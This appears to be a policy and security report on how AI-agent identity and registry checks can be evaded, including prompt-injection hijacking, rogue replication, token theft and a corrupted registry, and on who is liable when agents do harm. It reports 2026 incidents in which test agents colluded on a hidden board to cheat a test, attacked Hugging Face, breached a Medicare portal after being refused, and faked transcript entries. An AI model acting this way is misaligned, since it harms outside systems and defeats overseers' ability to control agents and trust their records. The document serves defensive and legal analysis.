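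Proof of personhood rules out most invented people, but real people can sell their credentials. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that buyers in China were paying as little as $30 for iris-scan credentials that Worldcoin, now called World, had issued to people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere. The company, which had about 1.7 million sign-ups at the time, told The Block that it knew of "a few hundred instances" in which people had signed up and sent the credential to someone else's app.

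Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 to give each person one vote and one reward, made such sales difficult but still lost control of its accounts. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) describes what happened frankly, although Nikulin is one of Idena's founders. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to solve six picture puzzles within the same two minutes, so hardly anyone could keep more than one account. Idena also locked up 20 percent of each account's earnings. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw this money, but doing so ended the account's verified status. Buying an account was therefore risky, because the seller could withdraw the money after the sale and leave the buyer with nothing.

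The locked money didn't prevent people from renting out their Idena accounts. "Puppeteers" had real people solve the puzzles each round and controlled their accounts the rest of the time. At best, the puppeteers paid them. A round earned an account only $2 to $14. Even so, by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 percent. No bots got past the puzzles in that period. Idena then moved to a compromise between equal weight per person and weight based on money.

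Voters earn nothing for rating on a marketplace, so an actor would have less reason to keep puppets permanently. But someone who stands to gain $5,000 from one vote could easily afford to hire people just for that vote.

Employers check identities more carefully than most websites do, and North Korean IT workers have got past those checks for years. These workers are people rather than AI agents, but the same methods could give one actor many apparent principals. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) describes an operation that used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies. Accomplices in the United States kept the workers' company laptops at home, and shell companies with no staff received the wages. The accomplices earned nearly $700,000 in total, or almost $9,000 per stolen identity.

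A mistaken check by one organisation can also mislead the next. A security researcher quoted in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) says that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for workers in such schemes.

The accomplices are the easiest people in these operations to prosecute because they live in the country they defraud. Two received prison sentences, one of nine years and the other of more than seven. Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026) counts eight convictions of American laptop hosts within five months. The latest two hosts were each sentenced to 18 months and had to forfeit $15,100 and $89,000 respectively. The prosecutions had not ended recruitment by September 2026, when federal agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other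 devices, as Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*.

*Beneficial ownership* rules are meant to expose shell companies by requiring companies to report the people who ultimately own or control them. Britain, for example, has a public register of anyone who holds more than 25 percent of a company's shares or votes. A marketplace could use such a register to count owners instead of companies.

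But coverage is patchy. In March 2025, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau exempted companies formed in the United States from the federal reporting rule. A register also depends on what companies declare. In the North Korean case, it would probably have listed the Americans who set up the shell companies, not the people they worked for. Investigators could have questioned those Americans, but a marketplace couldn't have used the register to get the right count.

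These figures allow a rough estimate of what 49 extra votes would cost under different checks:

| What the owner has to obtain | Price for one | Price for 49 |
|---|---|---|
| A code for a US phone number | $0.26 | $13 |
| A rented participant, at Idena's highest reward | $14 per round | $686 |
| A World credential, at the lowest reported price | $30 | $1,470 |
| A synthetic identity, at the lowest reported price | $200 | $9,800 |
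| A stolen identity with an American accomplice | almost $9,000 | about $429,000 |

The prices come from different markets and years, and the last one paid for several years of employment fraud, so only the rough size of each matters. If winning were worth $5,000, only the first three methods would be profitable.

### Real people who act together

The owner doesn't need false identities if other shopkeepers will help. In a marketplace of fifty shops, the owner and 25 allies form a majority, and a small payment might persuade those allies. Every voter is then a real person with one credential, and every vote can be traced to the person who cast it.

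Ohlhaver and colleagues found it hard to distinguish voluntary cooperation from the use of puppets. Some groups on Idena seemed to be cooperating freely, while in others one operator gave the orders, and the blockchain's records looked much the same in both cases. They conclude that a system meant to stop one actor from controlling many people also has to solve the problem of collusion. That seems right for any service that has only account and vote data, because it can check that a voter is human but not why the voter chose a particular supplier.

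AI agents make collusion easier to organise. One agent could negotiate with all 49 other owners in an afternoon. If those owners also let their agents vote, the agents can carry out the deal without anyone having to remember it. Agents from different owners may also coordinate without any deal, which Reid and colleagues list among the risks of shared environments.

The traditional defence against vote-buying is a secret ballot, because buyers can't check how the seller voted. It doesn't help when the buyer has the voter's key or controls the voter's agent, since the buyer then casts the vote. Ohlhaver and colleagues add that software that blocks vote-buying on a blockchain may encourage people to arrange it privately, which can be cheaper.

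Services can also look for accounts that behave alike, but the results need careful interpretation. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) searched for "puppets" among 174,458 AI agents and flagged 66.1 percent of them. In a manual check of 200 flagged accounts, 94 percent appeared to be puppets.

However, the 66 percent includes any agent that triggered at least one of four signals. Posting three or more times less than a second apart flagged 98,504 agents, and posting nearly identical text flagged 80,960. An agent working on its own can trigger either signal. The signal closest to coordination, more than ten agents posting in the same thread within five seconds, flagged only 27 agents. The 66 percent is therefore better evidence of automated posting than of common control.

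*Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for more direct clues on Moltbook, such as agents that posted identical text, were active in the same ten-minute periods or had the same name with different numbers at the end. These clues are useful for finding operators who don't try to hide, but they wouldn't reveal that 25 shopkeepers had agreed on a vote over the phone.

Another approach is to give less weight to agreement among people with close ties. Ohlhaver and colleagues favour systems that account for such ties instead of treating everyone as independent. This would reduce a bribed group's influence if the service knew how the members were connected, but it would also reduce the influence of an honest trade association whose members all had trouble with the same supplier. The service would also need to know a great deal about its users' relationships.

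### Agents without a registration

A registry has no record of agents that people run themselves on open-weight models, whose parameters are public. The operators in Frenkel and colleagues' article ran their agents this way. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent without a verified identity can cheat a business partner and return as someone else.

A supplier can't force these agents to register, but it can limit how much it risks by dealing with them. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations treat unknown agents as untrusted and decide in advance which ones to deal with, for how much money and after what checks. They also suggest hard limits on how fast each agent may act.

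All unregistered agents should share one limit, because separate limits would again reward whoever runs the most agents. An actor with a thousand agents could still use up the shared limit and shut out honest unregistered users, but registered customers would keep their service.

An agent can also avoid the limit by posing as a person. Anonymous tokens like those in Porcelli's scheme would prevent much of this evasion, because the agent would have to use tokens from a person's limited supply.

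An agent might also leave the registered population without its principal's approval. Reid and colleagues describe *rogue replication*, in which an agent copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids being shut down. The organisation that deployed the agent may believe it has stopped it while the copies continue to act, and their actions still lead back to that organisation. Syros and colleagues cite work showing that self-replication by AI agents is feasible. It is less clear whether copies could keep running for months while paying for computing power and evading attempts to stop them.

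The proposed safeguards are caps on the number of agents, on computing resources and on total spending. A spending cap seems the most robust because it doesn't depend on finding every copy. If each copy uses $4 of computing a day and the account holds $200, fifty copies can run for one day. Credentials that expire unless a human renews them would also cut the copies off from registered services.

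Neither measure stops an agent that earns its own money or breaks into someone else's computers. For that case, Reid and colleagues suggest deploying only models too weak to replicate, but they note that finding the capability threshold for replication takes specialised research. As models improve, following this advice also means giving up more of what makes agents useful.

### Borrowed credentials

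Many access tokens work for whoever presents them, so an agent that obtains another agent's token can act with that agent's authority. An exposed database at Moltbook let outsiders do this with the tokens of 1.5 million agents.

An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. If a token lasts an hour and a thief takes it at a random moment, it will work for another 30 minutes on average. The request limits in SAGA, Syros and colleagues' registry system, restrict a thief further. Tighter limits are safer but require agents to contact the registry more often. In SAGA, the user whose agent receives the requests chooses the limits.

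Binding a token to its holder protects better against theft. To use the token, the agent has to prove that it has a secret key, which it never sends to anyone. Someone who copies the token from a log can't use it without the key.

Binding is much less effective when the holder is willing to share access. The holder can give away the key along with the token. Secure hardware can prevent anyone from copying the key, but the holder can still relay another agent's requests. The laptop farms worked in much the same way. The machines employers had issued stayed in American homes while people abroad operated them remotely. The US Justice Department therefore advises employers to verify workers' identities and watch for unusual logins.

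Sharing one credential among fifty agents makes them harder to trace but gives their owner no extra votes. The main danger to vote counts is that one actor could borrow fifty people's credentials. People would probably be more reluctant to lend a credential that also gave access to their bank account or medical records, but a thief could then do much more harm with it.

### Hijacked agents

An outsider can evade both tracing and headcounts without using a false identity by tricking someone else's agent into acting for them, which is known as the confused deputy problem. This works because the record lists the agent's owner, not the outsider.

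There is good evidence that such attacks work. Laws and colleagues mention EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became known in June 2025. One malicious email could make the assistant leak data without the user clicking anything. Reid and colleagues cite attacks hidden in the documentation of "skills", which are add-on instructions that agents download from marketplaces, and report that some of these attacks have occurred outside the laboratory. They also cite an experiment in which researchers contaminated a small part of the data used to train agents. The agents then leaked confidential information in more than 80 percent of attempts, and further training didn't remove the problem.

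Shared tools and models matter most for an actor who wants to capture many agents. If fifty shops' agents use the same price-comparison tool, an attacker who corrupts it may reach all fifty at once. The attack would then take almost the same effort however many agents it captured.

When agents deliberate together, an attacker may not need to control a majority of them. Reid and colleagues describe an experiment in which a single persuasive adversary in a debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points and moved more than 30 percent of the group towards a false answer.

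It's less clear how often an attacker could take over a whole group of agents with different owners. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, reviewed 66 studies and closely examined 22 that had published their code, data or other test materials. Most of the evidence in those 22 concerned single agents, and few studies tested defences against attackers who adapt to them.

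Several defences make hijacking harder. Developers can sign their tools, so an agent can check who published a tool and whether anyone has altered it since. A signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, so a registry still has to withdraw bad tools quickly. Software can also treat a tool's output as information and remove anything that looks like an instruction. The filtering takes some judgement, because a supplier's page may legitimately tell buyers how to place an order.

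Narrow permissions limit the damage when these filters fail. The marketplace could also require owners to confirm their agents' votes personally. Someone who hijacked fifty agents would then still have to deceive fifty people, and one confirmation every few months is unlikely to tire owners.

If the log includes what the agent read as well as what it did, investigators can find the hidden instruction after an attack and may be able to trace it to the tool. Reid and colleagues recommend logging tool responses so that organisations can reconstruct an attack together. However, tracing the instruction to the tool identifies only the tool's publisher, who may also be a victim.

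### A dishonest registry

All the counting and tracing described so far depends on a registry that works correctly. Laws and colleagues tested what happens to SAGA when an attacker controls part of the Provider, its central registry. They carried out 16 attacks, including ones that blocked honest users, exposed private data and let agents make forbidden contacts. One attack skipped the check that a new user is human. The Provider then admitted a fake user, and every agent registered under that name had a valid record that couldn't be traced to a real person.

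An honest operator who discovered this would have to verify every user again or compare its entire list with the outside identity service's records.

Ordinary backups don't prevent such attacks. A registry may keep its data on three machines so that it survives if one crashes, but the machines generally follow whichever one is in charge. In a *Byzantine fault-tolerant* system, the machines check one another's decisions, and four machines can withstand one that lies. Laws and colleagues compared this form of replication with two cheaper defences:

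| Defence | How it works | Requests handled, compared with ordinary SAGA |
|---|---|---|
| Full replication | Several machines must agree on every decision | about 1% |
| Monitoring | The cloud operator compares requests with changes in the database | about 95% |
| Client auditing | Users send test requests with known correct answers | about 85% |

Full replication is the only one of the three that prevents a false decision instead of detecting it later. Its speed is less of a problem than the 1 percent figure suggests. In tests across several continents, it added about 2.5 seconds to setting up contact, compared with 0.3 seconds for ordinary SAGA, while the language models took 8 to 34 seconds to run. The volume of requests to a large registry would be a bigger problem than the delay for users. A mixed design uses full replication only for the most sensitive users and agents. If they make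 up one group in ten, the average delay is about twice that of ordinary SAGA.

The two cheaper defences caught attacks quickly in the tests. Monitoring detected every attack after a brief delay. For auditing, suppose users run m checks every δ seconds, the registry misbehaves with probability α on each request, and a check notices misbehaviour with probability q. The expected time until an audit detects the problem is

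δ / (1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ)

In the test, the registry misbehaved on 30 percent of requests, and three useful checks ran every 15 seconds. Each check detected any misbehaviour on its own request, so the expected time to detection was 15 / (1 − 0.7³), or about 23 seconds.

But those tests didn't include false humans, and an attacker who wanted to admit them would be more careful. Only one of the four kinds of audit check covers this attack, by trying to register a user with invalid credentials. If the registry skipped the identity check for one applicant in 10,000, the expected time until detection would be 15 / 0.0001 seconds, or almost 42 hours.

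Even that is optimistic. Laws and colleagues assume that the registry can't tell auditors from ordinary users, but a dishonest registry only needs to recognise its accomplices. It could approve their invalid applications and refuse all others, including the auditors' tests, so the audits would never find anything wrong.

Monitoring might miss the same attack because it compares what users asked for with what the registry stored. Those would match if the registry accepted a false user and recorded the account correctly. To detect the missing check, the monitor would also need the identity service's record of whom it approved, which seems worth adding. People register far less often than their agents make contact, so a registry could also use full replication for new users and a faster system for everything else.

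None of this is enough if the whole organisation is dishonest. A company that runs all four machines can make them all give false information, and it may also control the monitoring. Independent organisations would have to run the machines, or at least hold separate records. *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* (Larkin and DiResta, 2026) says that Estonia lets citizens see who has accessed their personal data. A similar service that showed people the agents registered in their names could expose stolen identities. It wouldn't expose invented ones, because no real person would see the false registration and report it.

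Larkin and DiResta warn that some private issuers may be less secure than others or may go out of business, leaving their users to find a replacement. Services would then have to decide quickly which new issuers to trust, and an attacker could exploit the rush.

### Which evasions are cheap, and which are well contained?

No study compares all these evasions, so any ranking relies partly on judgement. The table starts with the evasions that existing defences seem to contain best.

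| Evasion | Cost to the attacker | Containment |
|---|---|---|
| Using a stolen token | Unknown | Good if tokens expire quickly and require a secret key |
| Running unregistered agents | Computing costs only | Good where a service can refuse them or give them a shared limit |
| Buying phone-verified accounts | Usually cents per account | Good if the service requires proof of personhood instead |
| Corrupting a registry | Unknown, but little for each extra identity once inside | Partial, and untested for a registry that favours accomplices |
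| Renting people or colluding with them | From a few dollars per person | Poor, though the cost rises with each person |
| Hijacking other people's agents | Unknown, and one attack may capture many | Poor for headcounts, better where agents have narrow permissions |

Running unregistered agents is the cheapest method, then buying phone-verified accounts. Renting people costs more, and using stolen identities with local accomplices costs far more still. Hijacking and corrupting a registry are hard to rank because nobody has published comparable prices and both depend on finding a weakness. Either could be very expensive to start but still be the cheapest way to obtain the ten-thousandth identity.

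If a marketplace required proof of personhood instead of a phone number, the cost of 49 false votes would rise from about $13 to several hundred dollars or more. The owner would also have to involve 49 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. This would be a real obstacle to someone rigging a rating of saucepan suppliers, but probably not to a government trying to influence an election.

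## Who is held responsible when many agents do harm?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had started the agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws, and it meant to keep each of them isolated. Nobody at the company told them to attack anyone. But about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they looked for ways to cheat on the test, and that search led to the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported these figures in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which draws on six days that three researchers spent at OpenAI's offices.

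All 700 agents had the same principal, so attribution should have been fairly easy.

### What Hugging Face could tell about its attacker

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own and cut off the attacker's access on July 13. Its logs contained more than 17,000 events, but with the help of AI, its staff worked out within hours what had happened, which credentials the attacker had touched and which activity was a decoy. They also concluded that AI agents had carried out the whole attack. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, names no suspect. The company didn't know which model the agents ran on, and it had to report the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

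The 700 agents looked like one attacker to Hugging Face, which described a single agent system working through many short-lived computing environments. That description was nearly right in legal terms, since one company had started all the agents, but Hugging Face had not identified that company from the logs alone.

The two companies made the connection on July 20, partly by luck. On July 17, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. While investigating that activity, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored on another company's platform. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the attack. According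 to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

Hugging Face had the server's name and might have identified the attacker without help, but a name doesn't show whether the server's owner ran the attack or was another victim.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. After an alert on June 27, its responders found agents using an improvised message board and decided the test could continue. After another alert on July 5, they found that agents had taken control of part of the research system. They shut that part down and revoked the agents' credentials, but testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

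### Could investigators trust the agents' own records?

METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 percent, were partly false because an agent had made it look as if it ran one command when it had run another.

The false passages that METR found were small trials. In one, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". The agents wanted to fool the test's automated scorer, which they wrongly believed would check how they had solved the task. In the cases METR saw, none of them said they were trying to deceive human investigators. Their preparations for the deception also left visible traces in the transcripts.

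The true share is probably higher than 7 percent. METR's automated search missed several cases, including one by the agent that founded the board, and more elaborate falsification would be harder to spot. Many transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity. Three people couldn't read so much material in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

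This doesn't cast doubt on who the principal was, because the matching credentials, server name and storage account didn't depend on the transcripts. It matters more when establishing what each agent did, and therefore whether OpenAI could have prevented it. One false line in a transcript could decide a dispute over 400 saucepans, so there is good reason to keep records that an agent can't write alone.

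### A breach that the victim didn't notice

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test, and the portal had refused it some of the information. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it saw patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling the impact "relatively minor".

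The government's systems didn't detect the breach. OpenAI found it on August 11 while reviewing its agents' past behaviour, and notified the responsible agency on September 10, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI sent the notice to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws. The company said it had spent the month in between "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

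| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Victim notices | By July 13 | Not before OpenAI's notice |
| OpenAI finds its agents' role | July 20 | August 11 |
| Victim learns who did it | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learns who did it | July 21 | September 24 |

Hugging Face took a week to learn who was behind the incident, and Australia took 84 days to learn that anything had happened. Good logs probably helped Hugging Face confirm the match as soon as OpenAI called. But both victims depended on a principal searching its own records and admitting what it found, which a malicious principal wouldn't do.

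### Why the law looks past the agent

A victim can't sue an AI agent, because agents aren't legal persons. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) explain in *Law at the Speed of AI* why making them legal persons would be difficult. Personhood brings duties as well as rights, and courts enforce duties by taking away money, liberty or standing. An agent has no money of its own and can't be jailed. A company can't be jailed either, but it acts through directors and employees who can lose their jobs or face penalties themselves. If a court fines the owner of a group of agents, the agents will behave the same way unless the owner changes the agents' instructions or permissions.

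DAOs, online organisations whose members vote with tokens, are the closest thing to an exception. The Marshall Islands and Wyoming let DAOs become legal entities, but this status doesn't extend to any software within them. Blycha and colleagues also cite the legal scholars Shawn Bayern, who argues that software could already direct a company under existing company statutes, and Lynn LoPucki, who warns that such companies could escape effective regulation. If Bayern is right, an actor with fifty agents could give each its own company, and a victim would face fifty apparent principals and have nothing to collect from any of them.

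Courts have so far held the organisation behind the software responsible. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for false information its chatbot had given a customer. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was in effect a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and rejected it.

### Permitted, forbidden and careless acts

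The law of agency determines when a deal made by one party binds another. It developed around human agents, so courts can apply it to software only by analogy, but it gives a fair idea of how they might decide the dispute over the saucepans.

A deal binds the principal if it falls within the agent's *actual authority*. This authority can be express, as when the owner tells the purchasing agent it may spend $1,000, or implied by the circumstances, for instance when a step is a normal part of the task. A deal also binds the principal if the agent had *apparent authority*, meaning the principal's own words or conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the agent had permission.

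Helper 17 was only allowed to request quotes, so it had no actual authority to buy 400 saucepans. If its token showed that limit, the supplier would struggle to argue that the owner had misled it. But if the owner had told suppliers that the shop's agents place all its orders, the supplier could probably enforce the deal despite the undisclosed limit. The owner can also adopt an unauthorised deal afterwards, for instance by selling the saucepans.

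Courts may enforce a deal that no human foresaw. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore court upheld trades that algorithms had made on a cryptocurrency exchange. Blycha and colleagues read the case as binding a company to its algorithm's conduct even if nobody authorised the particular trades. One judge dissented, and Blycha and colleagues think the concern raised in the dissent will grow. Attributing a programmer's intention to software at the moment it acts is already something of a fiction, and it becomes harder to maintain as agents do things nobody planned.

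An employer generally has to pay when employees wrongfully harm strangers in the course of their work, even if it had forbidden what they did. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had to pay because its driver obstructed a rival's bus, which it had told its drivers not to do. The employer avoids liability only if the employee was pursuing their own business instead of the employer's.

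By that standard, OpenAI would have trouble distancing itself from the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but they were still trying to score well on OpenAI's test. In a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face also concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the test.

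The analogy is imperfect, however, because an employer pays for a wrong that the employee committed, and software can't commit a legal wrong. A victim may therefore have to show that the principal itself was negligent, for example because it gave fifty agents more access than they needed or ignored an alert. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no bad intentions, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, but a negligence claim doesn't require bad intentions.

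Saying that agents are unpredictable does not help a principal either. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. After so many published incidents, anyone who deploys agents ought to know that they sometimes exceed their instructions. The law also requires more care as the danger grows, so the owner of a thousand agents should have to take more care than the owner of one.

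Criminal law fits less well, because serious offences usually require that a person knew or intended something. An Australian task force is considering whether the Medicare breach involved a crime. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks governments should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones.

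### What a delegation record leaves open

A record of who delegated what to whom is good evidence of actual authority, but it doesn't determine who is liable. Apparent authority depends on what the owner led the supplier to believe, which may go beyond the authority on record. The record also can't show whether the owner was careless to grant the permission. If an outsider hijacked the helper, the record shows a valid chain of delegation from the owner to an act the owner never wanted.

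A credential might even create liability, because a court could treat the token a helper presents as the owner's own statement about what the helper may do. Blycha and colleagues leave open whether courts would do so, including when the token misstates the permission. If courts did, a software error that changed "quotes" to "orders" in fifty tokens could bind the shop to fifty purchases.

### Developers, deployers and users

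OpenAI built the models, set up the agents and ran the test, so Hugging Face had one obvious party to blame. More often, different parties fill these roles. The shop's purchasing agent might run on one company's model inside another company's software, while the shop's owner chooses the task.

Broadly, each party answers for what it controls. The owner chooses the spending limit and how closely to watch the agents. The software company decides what helpers inherit by default, and if they inherit nearly all of the parent's tools, as OpenClaw's did, the owner could fairly argue that the company shares the blame. The model's developer is responsible for training and testing. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and organisations that deploy those systems will have to assign competent people to oversee them. The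 EU's new product liability rules also take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale.

A company that sells agents may also face claims directly. Workday's AI software screens job applicants for employers, and in *Mobley v Workday* (2024) a US court let a claim against the company proceed on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. According to Blycha and colleagues, Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that it could face claims over its agents' actions even where a customer had configured, deployed or supervised them.

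The parties can shift these costs among themselves by contract. For example, the software company might require the shop to cover its losses. But a supplier that never signed the contract can still sue either of them.

Responsibility is harder to divide when the agents have different owners. If the 700 agents had belonged to 700 companies, each company could have argued that its agent contributed very little. Blycha and colleagues raise a similar problem. If agents from different organisations cooperate in something unlawful, such as price-fixing, and no human agreed to the scheme, it isn't clear who would be liable. They report that banks have begun to block outside agents from customers' accounts, and a former head of AI at Morgan Stanley says one reason is the lack of agreed standards on liability.

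### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, including the access to Australian government data. His claims concern OpenAI's own conduct, so he doesn't need to establish that a company is responsible for agents as it is for employees.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office makes two claims against OpenAI. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and allowing agents into other people's systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"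 because, he says, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

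Bonta writes that OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But OpenAI writes in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, and that its own monitoring had raised alerts weeks earlier. This version does little to help OpenAI's defence, because those alerts support the allegation that it missed warning signs.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what counts as one violation. With two defendants, 80 incidents would come to

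80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

and 700 agents, if the court counted each separately, would come to $3.5 million. Neither sum would matter much to OpenAI. California also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices under court order, which could cost far more.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to target it alone for a problem that all the major AI labs have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Incidents at other labs suggest that the problem is hard to solve, but they also make it harder to call the harm unforeseeable. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

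### The case for strict liability

*Strict liability* is liability for harm regardless of fault, so a principal would have to pay for the damage its agents caused however careful it had been. Florida's attorney general included a strict liability claim in a June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

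The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). OpenAI would be an obvious defendant in a case like Hugging Face's. The liability clause seems less suited to a malicious principal, whose agents do what that principal intends.

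The best argument for strict liability is that the principal holds most of the evidence. Hugging Face couldn't have learned from its own logs that OpenAI had received an alert on June 27. Under strict liability, a victim wouldn't need to know about the alert, because it wouldn't have to prove fault.

Strict liability also makes a principal consider how many agents to run. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per month of doing $50,000 of damage to a stranger. A thousand agents then do expected damage of

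1,000 × 1/10,000 × $50,000 = $5,000

a month, or $5 per agent. If victims can prove negligence in only one case in five, the owner expects to pay just $1 per agent. An extra agent that earns $3 a month is then worth running for the owner, although it does more damage than it earns. Strict liability would charge the owner the full $5. Unlike a deposit on every agent, it would cost nothing for fifty helpers that do no harm.

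### Principals who can't pay or can't be found

Strict liability can be unfair to honest principals. The man in Arbel and colleagues' story, who only tapped "Yes" to a faster internet connection, would have to pay for whatever the agents did to the defence contractor. A shop would have to pay for damage done by an outsider who hijacked its agents, and could recover the money only if someone caught the hijacker. Blycha and colleagues add that businesses may avoid agents altogether if they have no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

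Insurance is difficult because agents built on one model can fail together. In the example above, suppose a single flaw makes all thousand agents go wrong at once, with the same 1 in 10,000 chance per month. The expected damage is still $5,000 a month, but it now comes as a single loss of $50 million. If the owner has only $200,000, the owner's expected payment is

1/10,000 × $200,000 = $20

a month, or 2 cents per agent. Strict liability then barely influences how many agents the owner runs, and the victims go mostly unpaid. A shell company with no assets has even less to lose.

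Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have money to pay victims and good reason to check the agents' permissions before issuing a policy. But a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders in the same week, so insurers would probably cap their cover. Making developers pay what principals can't would provide more money, but it works poorly for open-weight models because the developer can't switch off copies that users run or restore safeguards that users remove.

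Liability could also discourage companies from looking for incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own records, and what it told California about other incidents is now part of the case against it. METR acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by fear of deterring companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to report incidents would reduce this problem, especially if the penalty for hiding an incident were much worse than the consequences of reporting it.

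### Registering agents to a legal person

Blycha and colleagues propose a public registry that ties every agent to at least one identified legal person, much as a company register lists directors. Each registered agent would carry machine-readable legal terms, and software would check each action against them before the agent took it. The agent's authority could end at any time. Their definition of an agent includes copies and agents that other agents create, so the scheme would also cover the shop's fifty helpers. They argue that AI companies shouldn't own or operate the registry because they would have a conflict of interest.

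Organisations would admit only registered agents to activities with legal consequences. Before accepting the order for saucepans, a supplier would then know whom it could sue. Registration wouldn't prove that the owner had been careless or ensure that the owner could pay damages, and a shell company could register as an owner like any other legal person. Blycha and colleagues also accept that the benefit depends on how many participants register. They have begun simulations to compare the harm done by agents with and without the proposed controls.

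A registry would have done little for Hugging Face, because agents that break into a system don't have to identify themselves. Australia mainly needed earlier notice. If the law had required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of finding it, the government would have known by August 14.
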